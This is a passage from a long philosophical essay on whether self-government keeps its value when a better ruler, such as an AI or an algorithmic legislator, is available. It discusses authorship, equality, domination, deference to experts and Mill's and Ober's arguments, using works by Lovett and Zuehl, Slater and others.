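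This doesn't justify self-government in the better-ruler case, where the ruler's results are better even after counting any loss of cooperation. It also makes authorship valuable only as a way of getting people to cooperate, and for that it is enough that they *believe* they chose the law. A government that forged a referendum result would presumably get just as much cooperation until someone found out.

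### Disagreement about what counts as better

A ruler can be better only by some standard, and people disagree about the standards. Valentini (2010), in *Justice and Democracy*, distinguishes two ways people can disagree about justice. In a thin disagreement, people give different answers but agree about what would make an answer true. Two friends may disagree about whether Bob has flu or mononucleosis but agree that the answer depends on which virus is in his blood, so they can ask a doctor.

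When disagreement is thin, Valentini sees nothing wrong with letting experts decide. She imagines friends at a restaurant who each work out a different share of a long bill. Their film is about to start and one of them has a doctorate in mathematics, so she thinks they should accept his answer. She thinks that if we could identify experts on justice in the same way, we should let them govern, and that refusing would be even more irresponsible in politics because the stakes are higher.

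In a deep disagreement, people don't agree about what would make an answer true. One citizen thinks a law is just if it follows God's commands, another if it produces the most happiness, and a third if it fits principles that people would choose under fair conditions. They will also disagree about who the experts are. The first may want to consult a priest, and the third a political philosopher. Valentini thinks many political disagreements are like this, so people can't settle them by appointing an expert.

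One can still stipulate that the algorithm's laws are perfectly just, because a deity might know which of these citizens is right. But the citizens wouldn't know, and those whose view of justice it rejected would have good reason to think the algorithm was faulty. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who proposes actually handing power to AI. Bentham's Bulldog, for instance, would hand power only to AI systems that were good at moral philosophy, but there is no agreed way to test for that.

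The difficulty is smaller with welfare. People with very different ideas of justice all think it is bad when children die of cholera. If a ruler greatly reduced deaths from disease, hunger and violence, and made nothing else worse, almost everyone would have to agree that this was an improvement. Disagreement therefore gives people a better reason to keep control over decisions about abortion or religious schools than over decisions about sanitation.

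Valentini bases her case for democracy under deep disagreement on equal respect. If we impose our own idea of justice on people who reasonably reject it, we treat them as less than equal. She argues that we should instead listen to their reasons and then vote, because majority rule leads to the decision that the most people accept. But it isn't obvious that deciding by algorithm fails to treat people as equals, since no citizen then imposes her view on anyone else.

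Her discussion of lotteries suggests a reply. If a Catholic and an atheist learned that a coin toss would settle the law on abortion, both could object that nobody had listened to their reasons. The deity's program might be open to the same objection. But Lechterman's algocrat could listen to everyone at greater length than any parliament could, and then enact the law that the most citizens would accept. Some people would still feel that the citizens should have decided themselves. If they are right, respect must require more than listening to people and giving them laws they can accept, and it is hard to say what else it requires without appealing to authorship.

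### Knowledge and the right to rule

Estlund's warning against inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge depends on his definition of authority as the moral power to require people to do things by commanding them. A doctor may know exactly how to treat a patient's tumour, but her permission to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

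Estlund thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. If it had to satisfy everyone, a Nazi could veto it. The requirement excludes people who think their race should rule over others and people who simply want to dominate, but some mistaken views still qualify. Even if the pope really knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt that he did, so the government could not justify coercing them by appealing to Catholic doctrine. In the same way, citizens could reasonably doubt a ruler's wisdom even if the ruler really was wise.

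This is a good argument against a ruler who seizes power on the strength of superior knowledge. It is weaker against a people's decision to appoint one. A minority might object to the appointment, but minorities also object to ordinary constitutions. The people's grandchildren would have a better complaint, because they never chose the ruler. If they can no longer vote it out, they have to live with other people's choice about whose judgment to trust. But on Estlund's view their complaint counts only while their doubts about the ruler are reasonable, and they might not be reasonable after fifty years of excellent government.

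It is also unclear whether democracy fares better here than its rivals. Estlund claims that democracy finds the right answer more often than chance would. Valentini objects that nobody can show this without first saying what makes an answer right. In a country where 90 per cent of people are atheists and the rest are evangelical Christians, the Christians would reasonably think a lottery more likely to produce the right laws than a vote. So the disagreements that make it hard to prove that a ruler's laws are more just also make it hard to prove that a majority's are.

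*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* raises a different problem with deferring to an AI ruler. Power is legitimate only if people authorise it and can withdraw that authorisation. But if everyone regarded a system as superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to reject its judgment. The paper argues that people would then defer blindly, which would damage their self-respect.

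Valentini denies that recognising expertise harms anyone's self-respect. She doesn't feel insulted when an engineer knows better than she does whether a building is safe. Most of us would agree, but we can usually get a second opinion from another engineer, and we defer to engineers only about engineering. People might feel differently about an adviser they could never contradict on any subject. Even so, damaged self-respect is a harm like any other, so a ruler who caused a lot of it might not be better for people overall.

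### Equality among citizens

Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff defend democracy for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its decisions. Kolodny thinks people have a complaint when they stand below others, as a servant stands below a master or one caste below another. This is different from having less money or a worse job. A person can be in this position simply because someone else has much more power over him than he has in return, and he can't easily get away. The state makes final decisions, backs them with force and is very hard to leave, so citizens with less say than others over what it does are their inferiors. An equal opportunity to influence the state's decisions prevents this.

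Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), compares political equality with the equality we expect between friends or spouses. If a couple always goes on holiday where the husband wants, because he earns the money and could refuse to pay, the wife can object that his greater power settles what they do, even if he chooses lovely places. Taking turns or tossing a coin would avoid this, whether or not it led to better holidays. Viehoff thinks citizens have a similar reason to obey democratic decisions, because doing so keeps unequal power from settling how they live together.

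These views explain many people's dislike of benevolent dictatorship better than the argument from growth does. They also don't require anyone's vote to make a difference, which fits Kolodny's doubt that democracy gives individual citizens any real control.

Arneson replies that an unequal procedure might produce a more equal society. Suppose an upper caste is the majority and uses its votes to keep everyone else out of good schools and jobs. A ruler takes power and stops this. Both castes lose their political power and are now subject to the ruler, though the lower caste's votes had never done it much good. But a woman from the lower caste no longer has to step aside in the street or take her water from a separate well. If what matters is that people live as equals, she seems to have gained far more equality than she has lost.

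Defenders of democracy can say that equal political power is part of living as equals, not just a means to it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) takes this position on democratic institutions. If this is right, even a very egalitarian ruler takes away some equality. But equal political power can matter less than the other parts of living as equals, and the woman might reasonably think that the well and the school matter more to her standing than the vote. Someone who values democracy for the sake of equality should therefore be willing to accept even a human ruler if the society is unequal enough without one.

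Lechterman raises a more basic problem for the argument from equality. Giving some people extra power creates superiors and inferiors because it suggests that they are wiser than others or deserve more consideration. A dictator may expect people to bow to him, and his children will probably go to the best schools. But the algocrat is a computer system, so it demands no privileges, has no place in society and has no ongoing social relations with us. Lechterman concludes that if the algocrat also produced much better outcomes, the case for democracy would be hard to sustain.

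Kolodny's own theory seems to support this conclusion, since it covers only complaints about being inferior to other people. A farmer at the mercy of the weather isn't its social inferior. Some people might find it humiliating for human beings to live under a machine, but that isn't a complaint about inequality between citizens, who would all be equally powerless. Many religious people believe they are subject to a far wiser being, and they don't usually think this makes them inferior to their neighbours.

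### Freedom as having no master

Pettit gives a different account of what is wrong with a benevolent dictator. In *Republicanism* (1997) he considers a slave whose kindly master never beats him or gives him unreasonable orders. The slave can mostly do as he likes, but only because the master lets him, and he has to watch the master's moods and stay on his good side. Pettit therefore counts the slave as unfree even if the master never interferes.

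Governments interfere with people by taxing them and restricting what they may do. Pettit thinks a government can do this without dominating its citizens, provided that they share control over it equally. His test, in *On the People's Terms* (2012), is whether you can put a decision that goes against you down to bad luck, rather than to a will working against you or people like you. If the government builds a prison near your house after a fair public process that you and others control, that is bad luck. If a dictator picks the site, you may well suspect that he chose it to spite you.

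Assuming good results doesn't weaken this argument, because the kindly master gives good results too. But the deity's program does surprisingly well on Pettit's test. If it puts the prison near your house, nobody chose to do this to you, and you can call it bad luck with more confidence than under any parliament. You don't have to flatter anyone or watch their mood. The program is more like a storm than a master, because a storm can ruin your plans without subjecting you to anyone's will.

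On Pettit's view, the algocrat is still a master if it counts as an agent, but some philosophers think his standard is too demanding. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, it is neither possible nor desirable to remove every possibility of domination. One reason to agree is that a large enough group of your neighbours could always band together to interfere with you, and in a democracy they could do it by voting. On the paper's own account, people's freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a reliably kind algocrat might leave them freer than before.

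The paper also objects that the ideal of having no master conflates individual liberty, equality among citizens and collective self-determination, which are clearer when kept apart. The algocrat, for example, seldom interferes with anyone without good reason, and all the citizens are equally subject to it, so neither liberty nor equality among them is the problem. If their position is still objectionable, this seems to be because they no longer shape their common life. Pettit would say that a master is bad in himself, whatever the effects on liberty or equality. But the story of the slave, whose master was another man, probably won't satisfy a critic who asks why it is bad to live under a will that is kind, impartial and not human.

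### The people behind the system

Lovett and Zuehl's algorithm comes from a deity, who then leaves people alone with it. A real system would come from a company or a government department. Engineers would train it and could retrain it, somebody would own the computers, and officials would decide what information it received. Lechterman notes that present systems are vulnerable to hacking and human manipulation, and treats this as a reason for instrumentalists to distrust them for now. The same vulnerability gives people who care about equality or domination a different reason for distrust. An engineer who could change the tax law by editing a file would have far more power than anyone else, even if she was honest and never touched it. Her fellow citizens would be in the position of Pettit's slave.

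This is partly true already of the algorithms that governments use. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, looks at how explaining these systems changes the relations between AI experts, officials and the public. One popular approach is to tell people what would have changed a decision, such as how much lower their income would have had to be to qualify for a benefit. Another is to publish how the system works. Pamuk argues that both promise to empower individuals but create new kinds of dependence. A person who receives a page of code, or one carefully chosen fact about her case, usually needs an expert to tell her whether it is the right page or the relevant fact. She would need this help even more if the system made all the laws.

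Ordinary democracies also depend on people who could subvert them, such as generals and the officials who count votes. We don't usually call these people our masters, because others watch them and can remove them. A country could try to control the engineers in the same way, with inspectors who answered to a parliament. This would work only if the inspectors could detect tampering with the system and the parliament was willing to act on what they found. If the parliament could also overrule the system or switch it off, the people would have kept a good deal of their power.

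Some critics think that rule by algorithm is illegitimate because people can't understand how the algorithm reaches its decisions. Danaher gives the best-known version of this worry in *The Threat of Algocracy*, where he asks whether governments' growing reliance on algorithms makes public decisions less legitimate. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of the government's obligations to them. For example, a minister who closes a hospital and refuses to say why has failed to give the public an explanation he owes them. An algorithmic ruler doesn't seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards we use for human rulers have less force against it, and that anyone who still thinks its rule illegitimate needs a new reason.

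Volkov's point is a good reply to the objection to the deity's program. A program can't fail in a duty to explain itself if it has no duties, just as it can't be a social superior if it has no place in society. But people who put a real system in charge do have duties, and handing the work to a machine doesn't remove them. If a company let a program choose which employees to dismiss, the employees could still demand reasons from the company. Citizens could likewise demand reasons from whoever installed the system that governs them and kept it running, and those people might be unable to give any.

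Opacity also makes it harder to know whether a ruler governs well. In the better-ruler case nobody has to check, because good results are assumed. People would have to judge a real system by its record, but it could do well for twenty years and then face a situation unlike any in that record. If nobody understood its decisions, people might not notice a mistake until the damage was done.

### What remains in the better-ruler case

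The argument from growth and the argument that people cooperate more under their own rules both fail once we stipulate a ruler, human or program, with better results. Equality and freedom from domination still give people a reason to refuse a human ruler, however good, but not the deity's program, which has no will and which nobody controls. The complaint about opacity no longer applies, because nobody is left who owes an explanation. Estlund's objection applies only while somebody can reasonably doubt the program's wisdom. Disagreement about justice also makes people doubt that the program is better, but we have stipulated that it is. Anyone who would still refuse the program needs another reason.

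All these defences apply again to any system that people could build, and how strongly they apply depends on who can change it. If a few engineers or officials can, the other citizens have superiors, and perhaps masters. If the citizens can change it together, and understand it well enough to know when they should, they keep the final say and still partly govern themselves. If nobody can change it, nobody has power over anyone else through it, but the people can't correct its mistakes or take back the power they gave up.

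## Whether citizens can be the authors of collective decisions

Lovett and Zuehl think that people who adopted the legislative algorithm would lose joint authorship of their laws. An obvious objection is that citizens never had it. Suppose a country holds a referendum on raising the retirement age from 65 to 67. Five million people vote for the reform and four million against. If any one supporter had voted the other way, it would still have won by 999,998 votes. It is hard to see how she could be an author of a reform that would have passed without her vote. The same is true of every other supporter, so perhaps self-government doesn't make anyone an author of collective decisions.

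### One vote among millions

One version of this objection holds that people author only what they cause, and that an act causes a result only if the result would not have happened without it. Almost no single vote changes the result, so on this view almost no voter authors the decision.

Lovett and Zuehl agree that authorship requires causation, since liking how your life has turned out doesn't make you its author. But they think the test for causation is too narrow, because it implies that none of the five million supporters caused the reform to pass, even though it passed because of their votes. If ten people push a car out of a ditch when eight could have managed it, each of the ten still helped to move the car. Likewise, each vote for the reform was a partial cause of its passing.

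However, it is easy to be a partial cause of a result. The bus driver who took some of the supporters to the polling station also helped the reform pass, and he may have voted against it. So the reply shows that voters can be authors of a result they didn't individually decide, but not that they are.

Kolodny puts the objection in terms of control. People care about deciding for themselves whom to marry and what work to do. A country's decisions are never up to one citizen in this way, even when they match what she wanted. If authorship requires control, having a say in a decision isn't enough to make her its author.

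One could answer that control comes in degrees. In *Ruling together*, a doctoral dissertation on the value of democracy, Kapelner (2021) distinguishes having control over something from being in control of it. People who are free to choose their occupation have control over their careers, although employers and the labour market also affect what happens. A vote gives a citizen some control over an election because it changes her candidate's margin by one vote. But Kapelner questions the comparison, because someone looking for work decides alone which jobs to apply for. If the whole country voted on who got which job, each of us would have some influence over our own career, but few people would say we were free to choose it.

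Lovett and Zuehl accept that no citizen controls what the state does, and that millions of people couldn't each control it at once. They deny that authorship always requires control, so they don't rely on citizens having small amounts of control.

### Intentions that people share

If you choose a colour for your house and paint it yourself, you are the sole author of its colour. If you and the person you live with decide on blue and paint the house together, the colour expresses an intention you share. Neither of you controlled the result, and perhaps neither would have wanted to paint the house alone, but it would be strange to say the colour had no author.

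Lovett and Zuehl base their account of such intentions on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. In their view, people jointly intend to do something when they meet three conditions:

1. They share an aim. Each of them aims that they do it together.
2. They have compatible plans. Each plans to contribute, and they can all carry out their plans together.
3. They are mutually responsive. Most of them are disposed to do their part just in case they think enough others will do theirs for it to help.

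You and your partner both intend to paint the house together. You plan to paint the front and back, and your partner plans to paint the sides. You wouldn't start if you knew your partner wasn't going to turn up. When an intention like this brings about its result in the normal way, everyone who shares it is a joint author of the result.

A jazz quartet meets the same conditions. Each player wants the four of them to play something beautiful, each has a different part, and when the drummer changes tempo the clarinettist follows. No player controls how the piece sounds, but each can reasonably think of it as something she helped to make. Lovett and Zuehl think this is also true of large marching bands and of businesses with thousands of partners. Kapelner gives the example of two people writing a paper. Both can regard it as their own work, although each needs the other's agreement to make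 changes. If only one of them had a veto, they could no longer both regard it that way.

Joint authorship differs from two more familiar ideas of how citizens might author their laws. Lovett and Zuehl call the first atomistic, because it treats each voter as an author of the law in the way she is an author of her private life. The objection about control defeats this view. The second, which they call corporatist, is that the people form a single agent whose will the laws express. The people as a whole may well control what the state does, but it is unclear how this benefits any particular citizen. The will of the people is by definition distinct from hers, so the people could be autonomous without making her so. A shareholder who loses every vote isn't freer because the company carries out its decisions. Joint intentions, by contrast, belong to individuals, although nobody can have one alone.

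### A vote on pensions

The supporters of the pension reform share an aim only if they want to introduce it together. Most of them probably do, at least loosely, since people on the winning side of a referendum tend to say "we won". They can have different motives. One wants to protect her grandchildren from debt, while another expects his own pension to rise, just as one member of the quartet may play mainly for the money. But someone who wants the reform and doesn't care whether the voters or the central bank introduces it doesn't share the aim, even if he votes the same way.

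The supporters can easily have compatible plans, because each plans to vote for the reform and one person's vote never interferes with another's.

Mutual responsiveness is a harder condition to meet. Many people vote out of duty, or to show which side they are on, and would support the reform even if every poll predicted that it would lose by four to one, unlike the painter who stays at home when her partner doesn't turn up. Lovett and Zuehl require only that most people who share an intention be responsive, but they don't show that most voters are. It would also be odd if the reform's most loyal supporters made it harder for anyone to be its author. The condition is probably too strict, and it might be enough for voters to take account of one another beforehand by arguing, canvassing and compromising over the proposal's wording.

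Most theories of joint intention require everyone involved to know that the others share the intention, and that the others know this too. Five million strangers couldn't know this about one another. Lovett and Zuehl drop the requirement as too demanding for large groups, and leave open what should replace it.

The reform must also become law because of the vote. If the government had already decided to introduce it and held the referendum for show, the supporters would get what they intended without being its authors. But they don't have to write the law themselves. In Lovett and Zuehl's own example, many Democrats in 1932 want to create social security together and vote for Franklin Roosevelt to do so. If their votes lead to the Social Security Act of 1935, they are its joint authors.

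Finally, people need a real choice. When the American army helped to liberate France, the privates presumably shared this goal with the generals. But they couldn't have decided to liberate Belgium instead, because anyone who tried to organise this would have been court-martialled. Lovett and Zuehl therefore don't regard the army as an example of soldiers governing themselves. They also imagine a country that elects a right-wing party, but where a foreign power would have installed that party in a coup if the Communists had won. The voters got the government they chose, but Lovett and Zuehl think the threat makes them less fully its authors. By the same reasoning, an AI system that let people vote and stepped in only when they chose badly would reduce their authorship even in years when it did nothing.

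### Losers, abstainers and the badly informed

The four million people who voted against the pension reform didn't author it. Lovett and Zuehl accept this, and also that the more people in a country disagree, the less of this good they can have. But someone who lost this vote may have won others that produced laws she still lives under. She may also share an intention with other citizens about the general shape of policy. Two people who disagree about whether the British National Health Service should cost £190 billion or £200 billion can both intend that it should exist, and Lovett and Zuehl think this can make them joint authors of its existence. If the losing voter also thinks people should vote on such questions, she can be an author of the practice of voting on them, though this is much less than being an author of the decisions.

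The health service is a harder example than it looks, because most living Britons had no part in founding it in 1948. At most they are authors of its survival, and only if politicians have kept it because voters would punish them for abolishing it.

Lovett and Zuehl admit that a group always in the minority gets relatively little authorship. It would therefore lose relatively little if the legislative algorithm took over. They also conclude that small communities of people who tend to agree are often better placed to govern themselves. This is a reason to give local government more power, but it also seems to be a reason to draw borders between people with different opinions, which many democrats would dislike.

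Kapelner's more basic worry is that a vote is a share in the power to tell other people what they must do. The couple who paint their house blue don't make anyone else do anything, but the winning supporters of the pension reform make four million opponents work two more years. Kapelner cites Mill, who regarded the vote as a trust for the public and denied that anyone has a moral right to power over others. If authorship is good because it lets people shape their own lives, it is unclear why it should include shaping their neighbours' lives.

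The reform's supporters have to live under it too, and nobody can help shape common rules without affecting everyone who lives by them. This explains why citizens might want a share in making those rules, but it makes the comparison with choosing a spouse or a career less helpful. Those choices usually need the consent of everyone they bind, while a majority vote doesn't.

Someone who didn't vote in the referendum isn't an author of the reform, however pleased she is with it. Lovett and Zuehl say that people who take no interest in politics miss out on this good, since authorship of a policy requires at least some causal influence on it. This seems right about people who don't care, but it is less clear about a woman who would have voted if the polls had been close. She is a bit like a substitute who stays on the bench while her team wins, and who can reasonably feel that she was part of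 the team.

Voting isn't always enough either. A man who votes for the reform because he thinks it will *lower* the retirement age helps cause the opposite of what he intends. Lovett and Zuehl say that autonomous choices require some knowledge and rationality, and that voters who lack these miss much of the value of self-government. They also say that voters' intentions must be authentic. If a dishonest campaign has manipulated people into supporting the reform, they are poorly placed to be its authors. Many political scientists think most citizens know very little about politics and interpret the evidence to suit their own party. If they are right, real democracies give people much less authorship than they could.

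Lovett and Zuehl add that people may have a claim to govern themselves even if their political aims aren't really their own, just as parents may owe their adult children the chance to make their own decisions. But this would show only that taking self-government away from such people is wrong, not that having it does them much good.

### A share in a very large decision

In the early nineteenth century the liberal writer Benjamin Constant said that the influence of one person in a modern state was "lost in the multitude". In a country of 300 million people, a citizen with one vote might technically be an author of national policy, but to so small a degree that it hardly matters.

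Lovett and Zuehl think this objection assumes that a person's authorship of a policy is proportional to her individual influence on it, and they reject that assumption. They think her authorship depends on how much the policy owes to the *joint* intention, which tends to become more powerful as more people share it. She needs some individual influence, but it can be as small as the contribution of one atom in a brick that breaks a window.

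If numbers don't matter, one might ask why you shouldn't let the whole country vote on whom you marry. Lovett and Zuehl answer that you would often lose, and then you wouldn't be an author of your marriage at all. Even if you won, you could easily have lost, and people want their authorship of such things to be secure. These are good reasons to keep marriage out of politics. But no supporter of the pension reform has secure authorship either, since each would have lost if about half a million of the others had changed their minds. Lovett and Zuehl accept that this insecurity is a general disadvantage of joint authorship.

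The number of people who share in a decision probably matters too. Some physics papers have several thousand authors. Each can be proud of the discovery, but most would probably be prouder of an equally important paper written with one colleague. The joint intention of a large electorate can have enormous effects, as Lovett and Zuehl say, but each citizen's share in it can still be a fairly small part of her life.

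They also concede that a bad life, especially a morally bad one, may be worse if the person who lives it is its author. Self-government could then be regrettable when people use it to do wrong, and it would be valuable only if it was good enough, though they don't say how good it would have to be.

This concession makes it harder to accuse Lovett and Zuehl of fetishism, because a fetishist would presumably value self-government however badly it went. It doesn't make them instrumentalists either. If there is a minimum standard, it concerns how well a people governs itself, not whether someone else would govern it better, so a people that governs itself decently can meet the standard even when a better ruler is available. A majority that votes to enslave a minority does not meet it, and Lovett and Zuehl's argument then gives no reason to leave the decision to that majority.

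### Getting what one wants without deciding it

AI is making it easier to find out what people want without asking them to decide anything. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) discusses giving each citizen a personal AI agent that could learn her preferences and vote on her behalf. It also tests how well language models, the systems behind chatbots, predict which of two options a person prefers. The models did better for people who described themselves as younger, liberal and more educated. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 AI "voting personas" in 363 scenarios drawn from national elections and local votes on public spending. The personas estimate how people who abstained would have voted, in the hope that including these people would make results more representative.

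Suppose these predictions were always right. If a woman abstained in the pension referendum, her persona would vote exactly as she would have. The result might match people's wishes better than the real result did, but she would not have authored it, just as a train passenger does not author a railway law inferred from her ticket.

Lovett and Zuehl discuss a similar case, lottocracy, in which a lottery chooses ordinary citizens to serve as legislators. Its defenders could say that everyone else would support the same laws if better informed, or would have voted for those laws if chosen by the lottery. Lovett and Zuehl reply that this makes no difference to authorship, because laws can express only the will people actually have. Even an actual intention may not be enough. Lovett and Zuehl doubt that the result would express your intention if somebody else constantly arranged the world so that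 whatever you and your friends jointly intended came true.

It may also be a mistake to think that the people have one will that a system could match. In a paper on using AI to summarise public opinion, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), Revel and Pénigaud show that reasonable ways of combining the same preferences can give different results. In their example, seven voters rank three options. In the case of pensions, these might be working longer, paying higher contributions or accepting smaller pensions:

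| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Work longer | Pay more | Smaller pensions |
| 2 | Pay more | Smaller pensions | Work longer |
| 1 | Smaller pensions | Pay more | Work longer |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the seven will work longer. But if each first choice earns two points and each second choice earns one, paying more wins, nine points to eight. The rankings don't show which option the group really wants. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that an AI-generated summary of the people's will can help them think about what to do, but shouldn't bind them.

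Elections have the same problem, since a different voting rule might have produced a different winner. But in an election the rule is normally public, and people can take it into account when they vote. When a system infers people's preferences and then chooses how to combine them, none of those people has considered the rule it uses.

Revel and Pénigaud also contrast AI summaries with citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet, often over several months, to make recommendations on a public question. The members come to see themselves as a group, and claim authorship of their proposals both individually and together. People who separately type their opinions into an AI system don't form such a group. In Lovett and Zuehl's terms, they have no plans that depend on what the others will do, so they have no joint intention for the summary to express.

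Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, gives the example of an assistant who orders new furniture without asking his employer. She can reasonably feel that he has wronged her, even if she was about to ask him to order it, because she didn't authorise the purchase. Slater thinks that citizens similarly have to authorise their society's important decisions, and can't do this unless they know something about the decisions and the reasons for them.

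Slater puts this in terms of society's autonomy as a group, and assumes that what is true of a person's autonomy is true of a group's. Lovett and Zuehl would ask what this does for any individual citizen, as they do about other views that treat the people as one agent. But the example of the assistant still works, because the employer cares about having made the decision herself.

In Slater's next version of the example, the employer has told her assistant that he can make a wide range of decisions, including important ones that would usually be hers. He no longer wrongs her when he makes them, but she may still feel that something is missing, because she hasn't made them herself. So people can authorise someone to decide for them without authoring the decisions that person makes.

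### A people that votes to stop deciding

Slater imagines a country where an AI system called Landru (after a computer in *Star Trek*) uses surveys and social media to design policies. Its proposals are so good that politicians start passing them without developing any of their own. Then one politician ignores its advice, with bad results, and the angry citizens vote in a referendum to leave all policy to Landru.

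If the supporters of this handover meet Lovett and Zuehl's conditions, they jointly author it. It is harder to say whether they also author the laws that Landru then makes.

Many people vote for whichever party they think will do most for the economy. If that party wins and the economy grows as a result, Lovett and Zuehl regard these voters as joint authors of the growth, even if the voters don't know which policies caused it. Landru's supporters vote for Landru because they want better laws, and they get them, so it is hard to see why they wouldn't be joint authors of the improvement. They may not be authors of any particular law, but this is often true of people who elect a parliament.

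Lovett and Zuehl consider small societies in which elders make the important decisions but would lose power if they lost the community's support. The people are joint authors of being governed by the elders, but they are joint authors of the elders' decisions only if they determine those too. If the people couldn't easily remove their rulers, they would be authors of very little, however popular the rulers were. Voters in a democracy can choose representatives who share their views and remove those who don't, so their intentions continue to affect the laws. Their intentions would no longer do so after a permanent handover to Landru, who would take account of what people wanted only as information about them.

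Some people hand over their later decisions and still seem to remain authors of their lives. A woman who enters a convent and vows obedience may spend a morning scrubbing floors because the abbess told her to. She chose a life in which this would happen, and obedience may be part of what she wanted from it. If everyone in Landru's country felt this way, and continued to, it would be too strong to say they had lost all authorship of their common life.

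But the woman's vow binds only her, while the referendum also binds those who voted against it and everyone born later. People born later had no influence on the vote, so they lack even the minimum that Lovett and Zuehl require for authorship. After about eighty years, nearly everyone who voted would be dead, and the laws would have almost no living authors. Even the original supporters might change their minds. Lovett and Zuehl say that an autonomous life reflects a person's purposes as they develop over time, but an irrevocable vote reflects only the purposes people had on the day.

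The country could avoid some of these problems by voting again. Slater considers a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, but many people would then get to vote only once. He thinks the public needs a regular say because autonomy is a matter of how a life or a society goes over a long period, though he doesn't say exactly how often people would have to vote. Voters would also need to understand what Landru had been doing and why, which Slater thinks requires explanations that at least some people can follow and pass on to others.

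They would also need a real alternative. Lovett and Zuehl say that the labourers who built the pyramids weren't joint authors of them, because anyone who tried to organise the others to build something else, or to go home, would have been killed. Landru wouldn't kill anyone, but after fifty years without parties, candidates or experience of making laws, its opponents might find it very hard to organise another government, even if they won the vote.

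If the people could end Landru's rule whenever they wanted, and could manage without it, they would be in the same position as the people with the elders. They would be authors of Landru's rule, but not of Landru's pension law. To be authors of that too, they would have to learn the reasons for Landru's proposal and vote on it themselves, which is roughly what Slater recommends. They would then have taken back the decision they had voted to give up.

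## Whether self-determination is part of living well

Someone who accepts that citizens are joint authors of their laws can still ask why it matters. The members of a club can write its newsletter together, but they needn't lose much if they pay somebody to write it for them. Philosophers have given several answers, but some of the goods they name are effects of self-government that a good enough ruler might produce in another way.

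### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill calls it a disastrous mistake to think, as people often said in his day, that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Yet he grants almost everything this view assumes, including that the despot passes good laws, appoints the best people, runs honest courts and keeps taxes light. He remarks only that this is a lot to grant, since the despot would have to know what officials in every district were doing and would have no more time in the day than anyone else.

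Mill thinks the saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good ignores what would happen to the people. He argues that hardly anyone thinks hard about a subject unless it may have some practical use. Under a despot, ordinary people's opinions about public affairs have no practical use, so everyone except a few scholars and officials stops forming them. People still run their households, but within a narrow range of ideas. Their sympathies shrink too, because someone who has nothing to do for his country won't care about it. Mill even thinks a good despot does more harm than a bad one in a civilised country, because mild rule saps people's energy. He says nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

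This argument, like the one about economic growth, appeals to the results of self-government. Here the results are cleverer and more public-spirited people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly lists improvements in character among democracy's instrumental benefits. Mill's exceptions to self-government fit this reading. He accepts a temporary dictator who removes obstacles to freedom, as Solon did in Athens. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, find that he sometimes also endorses an enlightened despot who trains a people in industriousness and other habits that self-government needs. Mill judges such a despot by how his rule changes the people. He had in mind peoples he considered backward, including those under British rule in India.

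Mill doubts that a despot could keep developing people's minds and remain a despot. Real education makes people want to control their own lives. If the despot also allows a free press, sooner or later most people will oppose something he wants. He must then silence them or give way, which makes him a constitutional king. The legislative algorithm would face the same problem. A country that let its citizens argue freely about the algorithm's laws would have to decide what to do about a law most of them hated.

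Mill's claim that minds decay without politics is psychological and could be false. Amateur astronomers think hard about galaxies they can't affect, and nurses and engineers have plenty of practical problems to solve. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that taking part in politics is more likely to make people worse than better. If a ruler kept people's minds active in other ways, Mill's argument would give them no reason to want self-government back.

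### Natural capacities

The classicist Josiah Ober argues that people need to govern themselves to live well, and that keeping their minds active in other ways isn't enough. In *We're All Political Animals*, Ober (2021) explains that Aristotle meant his statement that human beings are political animals as a scientific description. Every kind of animal has capacities that suit it to its way of life, and using them is part of its well-being. A fish that never gets to swim isn't flourishing, however well it is fed. The capacities that distinguish humans are reason, language and a tendency to create things that a whole community shares, from defences to justice. Citizens use all three together when they argue over a hard public decision and then make it. If a wise monarch decides for them, they don't get to use their capacities in this way, so they aren't flourishing even when he decides well.

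Mill and Ober both think it is bad for people never to use a power, but for different reasons. Mill thinks it is bad because the power withers, whereas Ober thinks the disuse is bad in itself, even if the power stays intact. A fish whose muscles were kept in perfect condition by electrical stimulation would still be missing something if it never swam.

In an earlier paper, *Natural Capacities and Democracy as a Good-in-Itself*, Ober makes the stronger claim that joining in public decisions is necessary, though not sufficient, for happiness in Aristotle's sense. A benevolent dictator who met every other requirement of justice would therefore still harm her subjects.

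Aristotle himself was less definite. In his best city the citizens ruled and were ruled in turn, but he allowed that monarchy might suit some people, and he ended the *Nicomachean Ethics* by ranking a life of study above a life of politics. Ober acknowledges that his conclusion isn't quite Aristotle's. He also rejects Aristotle's beliefs that women lack sound judgment and that some people are slaves by nature. *The First Founding Father* also cites Aristotle's remark that people want to live together even when they don't need one another's help. This makes it hard to see political community as merely a bargain, but people under the algorithm would still live together.

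In *What Makes Democracy Intrinsically Valuable*, an interview with Andy Fitch, Ober compares people under a tyrant to a cat that has warmth, shelter and petting but spends its life in a small cage. The comparison is persuasive because a cage stops a cat from doing almost everything. The legislative algorithm would restrict people far less, since they could still reason, talk and make things together in families, firms, laboratories and choirs. Ober answers that self-government uses people's capacities at the highest level because it deals with the affairs of the whole community. A scientist working on a vaccine, or a couple bringing up a child, might doubt that politics would demand more of them.

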